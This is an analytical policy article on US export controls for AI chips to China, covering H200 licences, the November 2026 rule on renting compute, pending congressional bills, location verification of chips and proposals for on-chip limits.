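The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thinks Beijing is protecting its own chip industry and avoiding dependence on the United States by turning away chips that its companies want (The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*). Lutnick had himself strengthened the case for avoiding dependence in July 2025, when he said publicly that the aim of selling China older chips was to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

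### Do the sales keep China dependent?

A serious argument for selling these chips is that it keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, CUDA. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, and moving to Huawei's software means rewriting and debugging a lot of code. Every year that Chinese developers stay with Nvidia makes the move more expensive and deprives Huawei of demanding customers. Jensen Huang has long argued along these lines, and said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country".

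H200 sales would hold Huawei back only if they replaced sales of Huawei's own chips, and at present they mostly don't. Huawei already can't fill its orders, so a Chinese company that gets an H200 will probably still take every Ascend chip it is offered. The House Select Committee on China (2025) made this point when it objected to the H200 approval, citing a report that the shortage was bad enough for the Chinese government to ration SMIC's capacity.

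Prices also indicate that buyers in mainland China could not easily do without H200s. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) there. That was about three times its price a year earlier and nearly four times the price of a similar machine in Megaspeed's records.

In the short run, the sales add compute that China can't otherwise get. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have provided at least as much processing power as everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The chips that Nvidia appears to have sold come to about a tenth of Huawei's output. IFP's forecast suggests that unlimited sales would add far more.

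Beijing's rationing further weakens the dependence argument. If Chinese companies use H200s for training, where Huawei is weakest, and Ascends for running models, they benefit from American chips while Huawei keeps its customers, which is roughly the opposite of what Lutnick wanted.

Selling weaker chips could also keep developers on Nvidia's software. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are weak enough to need no special permission. It isn't clear how many Beijing will let in, but if they run the same software as the H200, selling them could create most of the dependence that H200 sales are supposed to create.

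The argument could get stronger once Huawei has enough memory, perhaps around 2028. An H200 or its successor would then compete with an Ascend, and a developer used to CUDA might not switch. That could also give Washington bargaining power, but only if Chinese buyers believe that supplies will continue. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments within months of the first deliveries, so a sensible buyer would take the chips but keep preparing to do without them.

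The evidence so far that H200 sales add to China's scarce compute is considerably stronger than the evidence that they slow Huawei down.

### What the controls cost American exporters

Nvidia loses less from missing sales in China than those sales are worth, because it can often sell the same chips elsewhere at a similar price. Huang has told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. At about $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have brought in around $100 billion, but Nvidia could hardly have supplied them all without making other customers wait. Its loss is the extra profit from having one more large customer, which is small while chips are scarce but could be large if demand elsewhere falls.

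Nvidia's write-down on the H20 was so large because the company had designed the chip only for China, weakening it to comply with an export rule, and had no other market for it. The H200 is a standard product, so the stock Nvidia built for Chinese customers should be easier to sell elsewhere, though it loses value with each new generation of chips.

The New York Fed's study from April 2024 is the best evidence on exporters in general. Its economists looked at American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market in the weeks after an announcement, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the economists found little sign that the suppliers replaced the lost Chinese customers with new ones elsewhere.

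Of these findings, the last applies least well to AI chips, because the study covers almost none of the AI boom, during which demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply. It may apply much better to makers of ordinary components and chipmaking tools, since they don't have other buyers waiting.

### The Gain AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Members of both parties disliked how the administration handled these licences. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". Congress has considered two ways of limiting the administration's discretion.

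The Gain AI Act would have required companies to certify, before exporting an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern, that American customers had been offered it first and weren't waiting for deliveries. The Senate included the measure in its 2025 defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress removed it, according to The Business Times. Weeks later, BIS adopted a similar condition that exports mustn't delay American orders, though a president could waive this more easily than a statute.

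A rule of this sort is strict when chips are scarce and has almost no effect when they are plentiful. That suits an American start-up that can't get enough chips, but it makes less sense for national security, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese army when Nvidia has spare stock.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would instead give Congress a say over individual sales, as it has over exports of major weapons. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing the sale to an adversary of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would then have 30 days to review the licence and try to block it.

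The bill would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China outright. The ban would last at least two years in the version that the House committee approved in January (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)), and at least 18 months in the version now attached to the annual defence bill. It would write BIS's existing policy into law, so a president could no longer offer Blackwells to Beijing as part of a trade deal.

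The review of individual licences might stop fewer sales than its sponsors hope. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto the resolution and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The requirement to notify Congress could have more effect. It took six months and an unusual use of Mast's authority for the public to learn that BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. With regular notifications, lawmakers would have known before the licence was issued.

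## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power

The H200 licences are for chips that Chinese companies would own, but many of these companies also rent chips in other countries. Until November 2026 they could legally rent as many as they wanted, including chips that BIS would have refused to let them buy. Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required licences for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters now have to find out who will use a chip as well as where it will be.

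### What Chinese companies could rent

BIS allowed renting because of a position it took long before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud. In January 2009, it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network wasn't subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On this view, the customer receives only the results of a calculation, so nobody has exported the machine.

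In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described one large rental. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks of Blackwell servers, with about 2,300 chips, from Aivres for around $100 million. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was to use them. Aivres also supplied Megaspeed, whose records list a much larger agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, probably for about 18,000 H200s.

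A year later the Journal reported that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. In *AI*, a blog post about that report, Parekh (2026) argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons.

BIS first dealt with a different gap, in the controls on buying chips. After it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz (2026)). On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales have needed a licence since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance didn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026)).

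For six months, a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba couldn't buy a single B200 without a licence, but an unrelated Malaysian company could buy 10,000 and rent them all to Alibaba.

### What now needs a licence

Under the November rule, anyone who exports AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre providing Chinese customers with computing power above 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). This limit applies to computing power for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, and for any company whose ultimate parent is based there.

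The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by putting 700 H100s in each of five connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

An operator may also need a licence long after the original sale. If it rents computing power in a data centre to Japanese customers and later replaces them with Chinese ones, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The rule also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers, because it sets no minimum share of American content.

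BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by Chinese entities. As with sales, an operator can't protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

A separate requirement covers shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final users are. The exemption for companies with a US parent depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. It doesn't exempt those companies from the limit on Chinese customers. The table applies both requirements to some invented cases:

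| Operator and location | Chips and customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | 500 H100s for Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the location |
| American company in Malaysia | 500 H100s for Malaysian companies | No, if the exporter files reports |
| American company in Malaysia | 1,000 H100s for a Shanghai company | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company in Japan | 700 H100s for a Shanghai company | No, below the limit |
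| Japanese company in Japan | 20,000 H100s recommending videos for a Shanghai company | No, exempt use |
| American company in Virginia | 20,000 H100s for a Shanghai company | No, the chips are in the United States |

The fifth case's exemption for commercial recommender systems will be hard to enforce. The same chips could run a video recommender during the day and train a language model at night. An operator that monitored network traffic and power use might notice, but BIS would have to rely on the operator to report it.

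Data centres already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This is milder than a threat of fines, probably because chips that were serving Chinese customers before the rule involve no new export or change of use.

### How much training the limit allows

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives just under 758, so an operator can rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. With newer chips the number is smaller:

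| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 95 servers of 8 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 4.6 racks of 72 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks of 72 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 85 | 1.2 racks of 72 |

The figures for the B300 and Rubin use Nvidia's advertised dense speeds. The law uses the bit length that gives the highest TPP, which is 4 bits for the B300. A customer who trains with 8-bit numbers would therefore get about a third less computation from 200 B300s than from 333 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the limit, and the H200s in Apex's agreement would be about 24 times the limit.

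Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s for 90 days, and each one sustains 330 trillion operations per second, the rate DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3:

757 × 330 trillion × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little under 60% of V3's training run, which would take these chips 153 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, would take almost 13 years. The limit therefore keeps Chinese companies from training a frontier model from scratch on unlicensed rented chips. They can still rent enough computing power to train smaller models or to adapt an existing open-weight one, which takes far less computation.

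The limit applies to each data centre, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them needing a licence. Combining the chips for one training run would be slow, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. But a small group of chips can run a whole copy of a model, so ten separate sites are nearly as good as one large one for serving users. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, and the rule looks weaker on running them.

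### Why renting can be easier to control than selling

Some researchers had seen rented computing power as a way for governments to oversee AI as well as a loophole. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks must. Providers would keep records on customers above a threshold of computing power and report high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered frontier developers and excluded most other customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training certain large models.

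Egan and Heim argued that controls on renting can be more precise than controls on sales, because the government can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. The provider can measure a customer's use from billing records, without looking at the customer's data. The records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, and multiplying these by the chips' peak speed gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. If DeepSeek had rented its 2,048 H800s for the 57 days it took to train V3, the provider would have known that it had run at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

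DeepSeek could perform 32 times as many operations with the same chips if it owned them and ran them for five years. No outsider could count the operations or stop them.

The advantage has limits. Once the customer has downloaded a trained model, ending the rental doesn't get the model back. Customers can also use front companies to hide their identity, as prosecutors say the buyers did in the Megaspeed case. And a provider that depends on one large customer has little reason to question that customer closely. Know-your-customer checks work best if someone other than the provider can audit them, and if the provider risks losing more than the contract is worth.

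Someone who wants the largest possible American lead will oppose renting even if the checks work perfectly, because a Chinese laboratory still gets the computing power after being correctly identified. Renting is more attractive to people who want to keep leverage over that laboratory, or to learn early that someone is training an unusually large model.

### The first weeks

Under the rule, BIS could allow supervised renting by approving a data centre on condition that it logs each customer's use, reports large training runs and cuts off access on request. Case-by-case review is also less strict than the presumption of denial that still applies when a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore wants to buy the chips.

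So far, though, suppliers have mostly pulled back. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers the customers have already ordered. Some operators that rent to Chinese companies have reportedly put their Nvidia chips up for sale, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

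SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That would rent about 180,000 H100-class chips for four years at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed. It isn't clear how much of this business was for Chinese customers, and some of the delayed business may return once BIS starts granting licences.

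If the retreat lasts, the United States will have given up most of the advantage that Egan and Heim described. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and run their models abroad. They would then train on Huawei's chips, licensed H200s or smuggled Nvidia hardware, none of which American officials can switch off.

The H200 licences make this harder to justify. BIS licensed Tencent to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, which would be 99 times the rental limit if they are all H200s. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence to rent Tencent 1,000 H200s, although it could cut off Tencent's access the same day if BIS asked. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so the rules don't favour renting even though it is easier to reverse.

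A defender of the rule can reply that this advantage was mostly theoretical. BIS did not generally require foreign data centres to report Chinese customers, and nobody was cutting those customers off, so until November Chinese companies got computing power with little US oversight. Requiring a licence at least gives BIS a way to demand oversight, and how it handles the applications it receives before the February deadline should show whether it intends to.

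### Who can enforce it

BIS warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The threat matters a great deal to Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

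The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). By 1 December Johari had complained to parliament that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of who had the chips. Malaysia has asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

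The request points to a practical weakness, because the sellers' records and the exporters' monthly reports go to companies and officials outside Malaysia. Malaysian officials can visit data centres in Johor any day but don't know which ones to visit, while BIS has had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Sharing the names would have little downside for Washington, apart from the risk that someone warns a suspect.

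Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would agree to American companies exporting the chips they produce there only to the United States, but would not accept American conditions that stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His answer is mainly about chip production, while the BIS rule covers importing AI chips and renting them out, so it doesn't settle what Malaysia will do about Chinese tenants. On 6 December Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, and ministers are assessing the impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

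Singapore's government has been more guarded. Its ministries said they were consulting affected companies and that they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

BIS hasn't made it easy for these governments to challenge their place on the list or get off it. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article in the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion and questions how the government will measure success. The number of licences refused would be a poor measure, since smugglers don't apply for them. A better one would be the share of chips shipped to each country that inspectors can later find in use by the declared customer.

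Another reason for doubt is that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Bureau has to enforce it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's outlet, The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Earlier rentals and the Remote Access Security Act

Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November also face some legal uncertainty. Morrison Foerster warns that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier deployments. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they had good reason to rely on. Those opinions are a weaker defence if the operator knew that a Chinese company was the real buyer and the contract was a rental in name only. Apex's deposits, which roughly equalled the full price of the machines, could raise that question.

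The dispute stems partly from the limits of BIS's legal authority. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports and reexports of goods, and transfers of goods within a foreign country. Logging in to a computer isn't clearly any of these. The November rule avoids this problem by controlling the shipment or transfer of the chip and making the licence depend on who will use the chip. BIS hasn't entirely withdrawn its older position that cloud computing is not an export.

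This approach doesn't work for chips that stay in the United States. As Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. That is a strange result for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. Still, the United States may be the least worrying place for such a data centre, because American officials could get a court order to inspect it.

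The Remote Access Security Act would amend the underlying law to add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, regardless of whether the chips were in Johor or Virginia, or when the operator bought them. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needs Senate approval. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought this bill or a similar one was likely to move forward. They support some restrictions on China but warn that poorly designed ones would damage American interests.

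The bill would give BIS direct power over rentals without requiring it to use that power in any particular way. BIS could ban Chinese companies from American clouds altogether, or let them rent under the kind of supervision that Egan and Heim proposed. For supervised rentals, the bill would be more useful than the November rule, because BIS could set conditions for a customer's access and change them without waiting for the next shipment of chips.

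## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

Malaysia has asked Washington who imports Nvidia's chips, but according to Tao Burga of IFP in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after the initial export. The Chip Security Act, now part of the annual defence bill, would make exporters provide one. The most discussed option is location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message as evidence of its location. It is cheap and can show that a working chip isn't in China, but it can't show who is using the chip.

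### How a response time limits distance

The usual design comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They compared several ways to locate a chip and advised against relying on GPS, because satellite signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

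In this design, each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took. An ordinary processor in the same machine relays the messages but can't produce the signature.

The check needs both the signature and the random number. Without a signature, any computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. If the number never changed, the owner could record the signed answer once and replay it from Kuala Lumpur. With both, a computer in Kuala Lumpur has to forward each new number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which takes longer.

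Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (milliseconds) ÷ 2 × 200

IAPS gives an example using real network delays. A message takes 9.33 milliseconds to travel from Osaka to a data centre in Tokyo and back, so a chip that answers an Osaka server in that time is at most 933 km from the server. That rules out China, though not all of North Korea. From Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km.

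The true distances are only about 400 km and 1,400 km. Cables don't run in straight lines, routers and the signing itself take time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip might be in Shanghai or in Tokyo with a bad connection.

With several servers, each reply puts the chip inside a circle around that server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If a server in Tokyo also got a reply within two milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 200 km of Tokyo, which would rule out North Korea too.

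This works much better for ruling out a country than for finding a building. The main island of Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor can easily answer a server across the water in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, which proves that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Ruling out mainland China is harder from Taiwan, because a server 150 km from the mainland would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds. To distinguish two buildings 100 metres apart, a server would have to measure differences of about a millionth of a second, far less than the ordinary variation in internet delays.

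### Tests on real chips

Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The best published error figures come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, who rented machines with various Nvidia chips and timed their connections to points around the world. They also checked whether the same measurements would rule out 11 false locations:

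| Machine | Points with usable timings | Result | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | Right continent only | 9 of 11 |

The differences come mostly from how close the nearest measuring point was. For the B200, one point got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of it. In the Sofia test, the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, too loose to rule out Reykjavik.

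In these tests the host machine answered the probes and the chip signed nothing, so the results show how accurate timing can be over the real internet, but not that a particular chip was at the other end. A design document with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites earlier studies that located ordinary internet hosts to within about 100 km, using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States.

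Identifying the chip depends on its key staying secret, but someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

### How a smuggler could respond

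An owner can delay replies on purpose, which enlarges the circle of possible locations until it includes places where the chip is allowed to be. The remedy is to set a time limit and treat the chip's location as unconfirmed if a reply takes longer.

Making replies faster is more difficult. A private fibre line can defeat a system that narrows the circles by assuming ordinary internet delays, as the unsigned design does, but not the formula above, which already assumes a perfectly straight fibre. Radio or laser links through the air could defeat that formula too, because signals travel about 50% faster in air than in fibre. The server operator can prevent this by using 300 km per millisecond instead of 200, but the limit for the Tokyo chip then grows to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS found that more than half of chips in permitted locations might fail this stricter rule,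 so the operator would need more servers.

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to keep the chip from responding. Once a chip is in China, its new owner can block the messages, and a chip in a crate can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method can't locate chips between export and installation, when much of the diversion happens. A missing response is useful evidence only if someone knows that the chip should have responded, so the system needs a register of which chips went where and when they were due to start working.

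With such a register, location checks would expose dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case, because a dummy with a genuine serial number on a sticker still can't sign a random number.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a product with some of these abilities. It lets a customer monitor its chips' performance across its data centres, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the location feature measures communication delays to servers run by Nvidia and was to be available first on Blackwell chips.

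Customers choose whether to install the software. An honest company can use it to check whether someone has stolen its servers, or to prove to a supplier that it still has them, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. The software could become an enforcement tool if Nvidia or BIS made installing it a condition of sale and followed up when a customer's chips stopped reporting.

### What the bill would require

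Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore apply to a reseller in Malaysia as well as to Nvidia and the server makers.

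The bill would let Commerce choose how to check where chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections of data centres, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chips. These differ greatly in strength. A company attestation, for example, is a signed promise, which everyone involved in the Megaspeed affair would presumably have given. The bill's effect therefore depends largely on which option Commerce picks.

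If a check can't confirm that a chip is still outside the prohibited countries, the company would have a reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the mechanism before having to tell BIS. It would also have to report signs of tampering. Under the provisions that Rehman quotes, a failed check would give BIS a lead to investigate but wouldn't shut the chip down.

The committee gave industry more time than the 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and could take up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman objects to these delays and to the bill's requiring only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back, or borrow some, before the inspectors come.

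Surprise is worth more than thoroughness here. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* chosen at random, then

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a tenth of the 18,900 chips in Megaspeed's largest H100 order had gone to China. An inspector who asked for just 30 by serial number would have had a 96% chance of naming at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing this by post, with the owner having one or two days to ship the requested chips to the nearest American embassy. They rate this and the main alternatives as follows:

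| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Inspecting on site | High | Labour and cost |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Needs a register and secure storage at embassies |
| Measuring response times | High | Reveals nothing until the chip is running |

The methods work best together, with response times as a cheap continuous check and inspectors visiting the sites that fail it.

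### Where the defence bill stands

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its earlier version of the bill that month by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

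The final text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December and is more than 4,000 pages long. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would give businesses new duties to track their chips and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. They also reported that the House could vote on the bill that week.

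Neither chamber had voted by 9 December, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass the controls within days. If President Trump signs the bill this month with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirements.

### Feasibility, cost and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with the H100 prototype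 and what Nvidia has since built.

The association has a better case on reliability. Suppose a million chips abroad sit in 125,000 servers, and each month one server in a thousand fails the check for an innocent reason, such as a rerouted cable. BIS would get 125 false alarms a month, far more than its officers could investigate in person. The unsigned design reduces false alarms by repeating measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. Nobody has published a false alarm rate from a large fleet, so Commerce could sensibly start with a trial on a few thousand chips.

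Cost is a weak objection to checking where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, even the highest estimate for the servers is $12.50 per chip a year, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Investigating failed checks would cost BIS much more than running the servers.

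A response-time check reveals roughly where a chip is and when it is on, but none of the data it is processing. Data-centre operators still have reason to worry about privacy, since a list of every chip and its location would be very useful to competitors and attract hackers. The committee's text only requires companies to report problems to BIS, but it lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Leaving the data with the companies protects privacy better, but BIS would then depend on sellers to report their own customers.

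Some critics also fear that tracking will drive foreign buyers to Huawei, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, though Huawei still has few chips to spare. But tracking could help sales if the US relaxed licensing for countries like Malaysia in return, as IAPS hopes it will.

### Chips already sold

The requirement would apply when someone ships or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover chips that stay where they are, including those already smuggled into China. But a company that resold its old H100s to a firm in another country would have to comply.

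IAPS notes that recent Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security hardware that could probably do the signing after a firmware update. But owners of chips already sold would have to install the update and let the messages through their firewalls. A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia would probably agree to this, while a smuggler's customer has no reason to. Even if the rule covered only new sales, it would apply to most of the computing power in use after a few years.

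### Beijing's suspicion of back doors

The bill seems to be part of why the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control the chip. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for exploring location verification earlier that month. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely, and argued that building either would be a bad idea.

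Transformer points out that response-time checks need neither. The chip responds to a query, and its owner can see and block the messages. Congress hadn't passed the bill, so no law required any of this for the H20. Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave them another motive for raising doubts about the H20.

Their worry about what comes next is better founded. The same secure firmware that answers a location check could also help restrict what a chip does. IAPS itself suggests that regulators could one day disable or slow chips that fail the check. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That plan gives Chinese officials grounds to doubt that Washington will stop at checking where chips are.

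Publishing the firmware's source code and letting foreign laboratories test it would help buyers confirm that a chip only answers location checks, but it wouldn't reassure them about later updates unless owners could refuse to install them. Beijing now objects to more than back doors. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers tried to add them to the defence bill.

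### What a location leaves open

For H200s that BIS has licensed for China, BIS would need to know whether a chip is in Tencent's data centre or an army laboratory, which may be in the same city. This requires much greater precision than checking that a chip is outside China. It also requires nearby servers inside China, which the Chinese government could take over. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers moved a machine's apparent location by about 700 km.

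Outside China, the larger gap is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user. Checking customers before a sale can uncover a hidden Chinese owner, but it can't identify who logs in a year later. To address this, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power a cloud provider has given each customer, which they rate as only moderately effective. Audits would at least cover the rental market, where location checks don't help at all. If a Malaysian operator rented 20,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai without the licence that the November rule requires, every chip would still respond on time from Johor and pass its location check.

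## Proposals for chips that limit how they can be used

An on-chip limit is a function built into a chip or its firmware that restricts what the chip can do without authorisation, wherever it is and whoever is using it. Such limits could let the United States sell chips more widely and still block the uses that worry it most. Researchers have proposed licences that expire, limits on how many chips can work together, and a secured processor that checks agreed rules before a job runs. So far these are mostly designs, simulations and partial prototypes, and a determined government with the chips in its own laboratories could probably defeat them.

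### Licences that expire

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed putting a security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. This licence, a small signed file unrelated to an export licence, would work much like a software subscription. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

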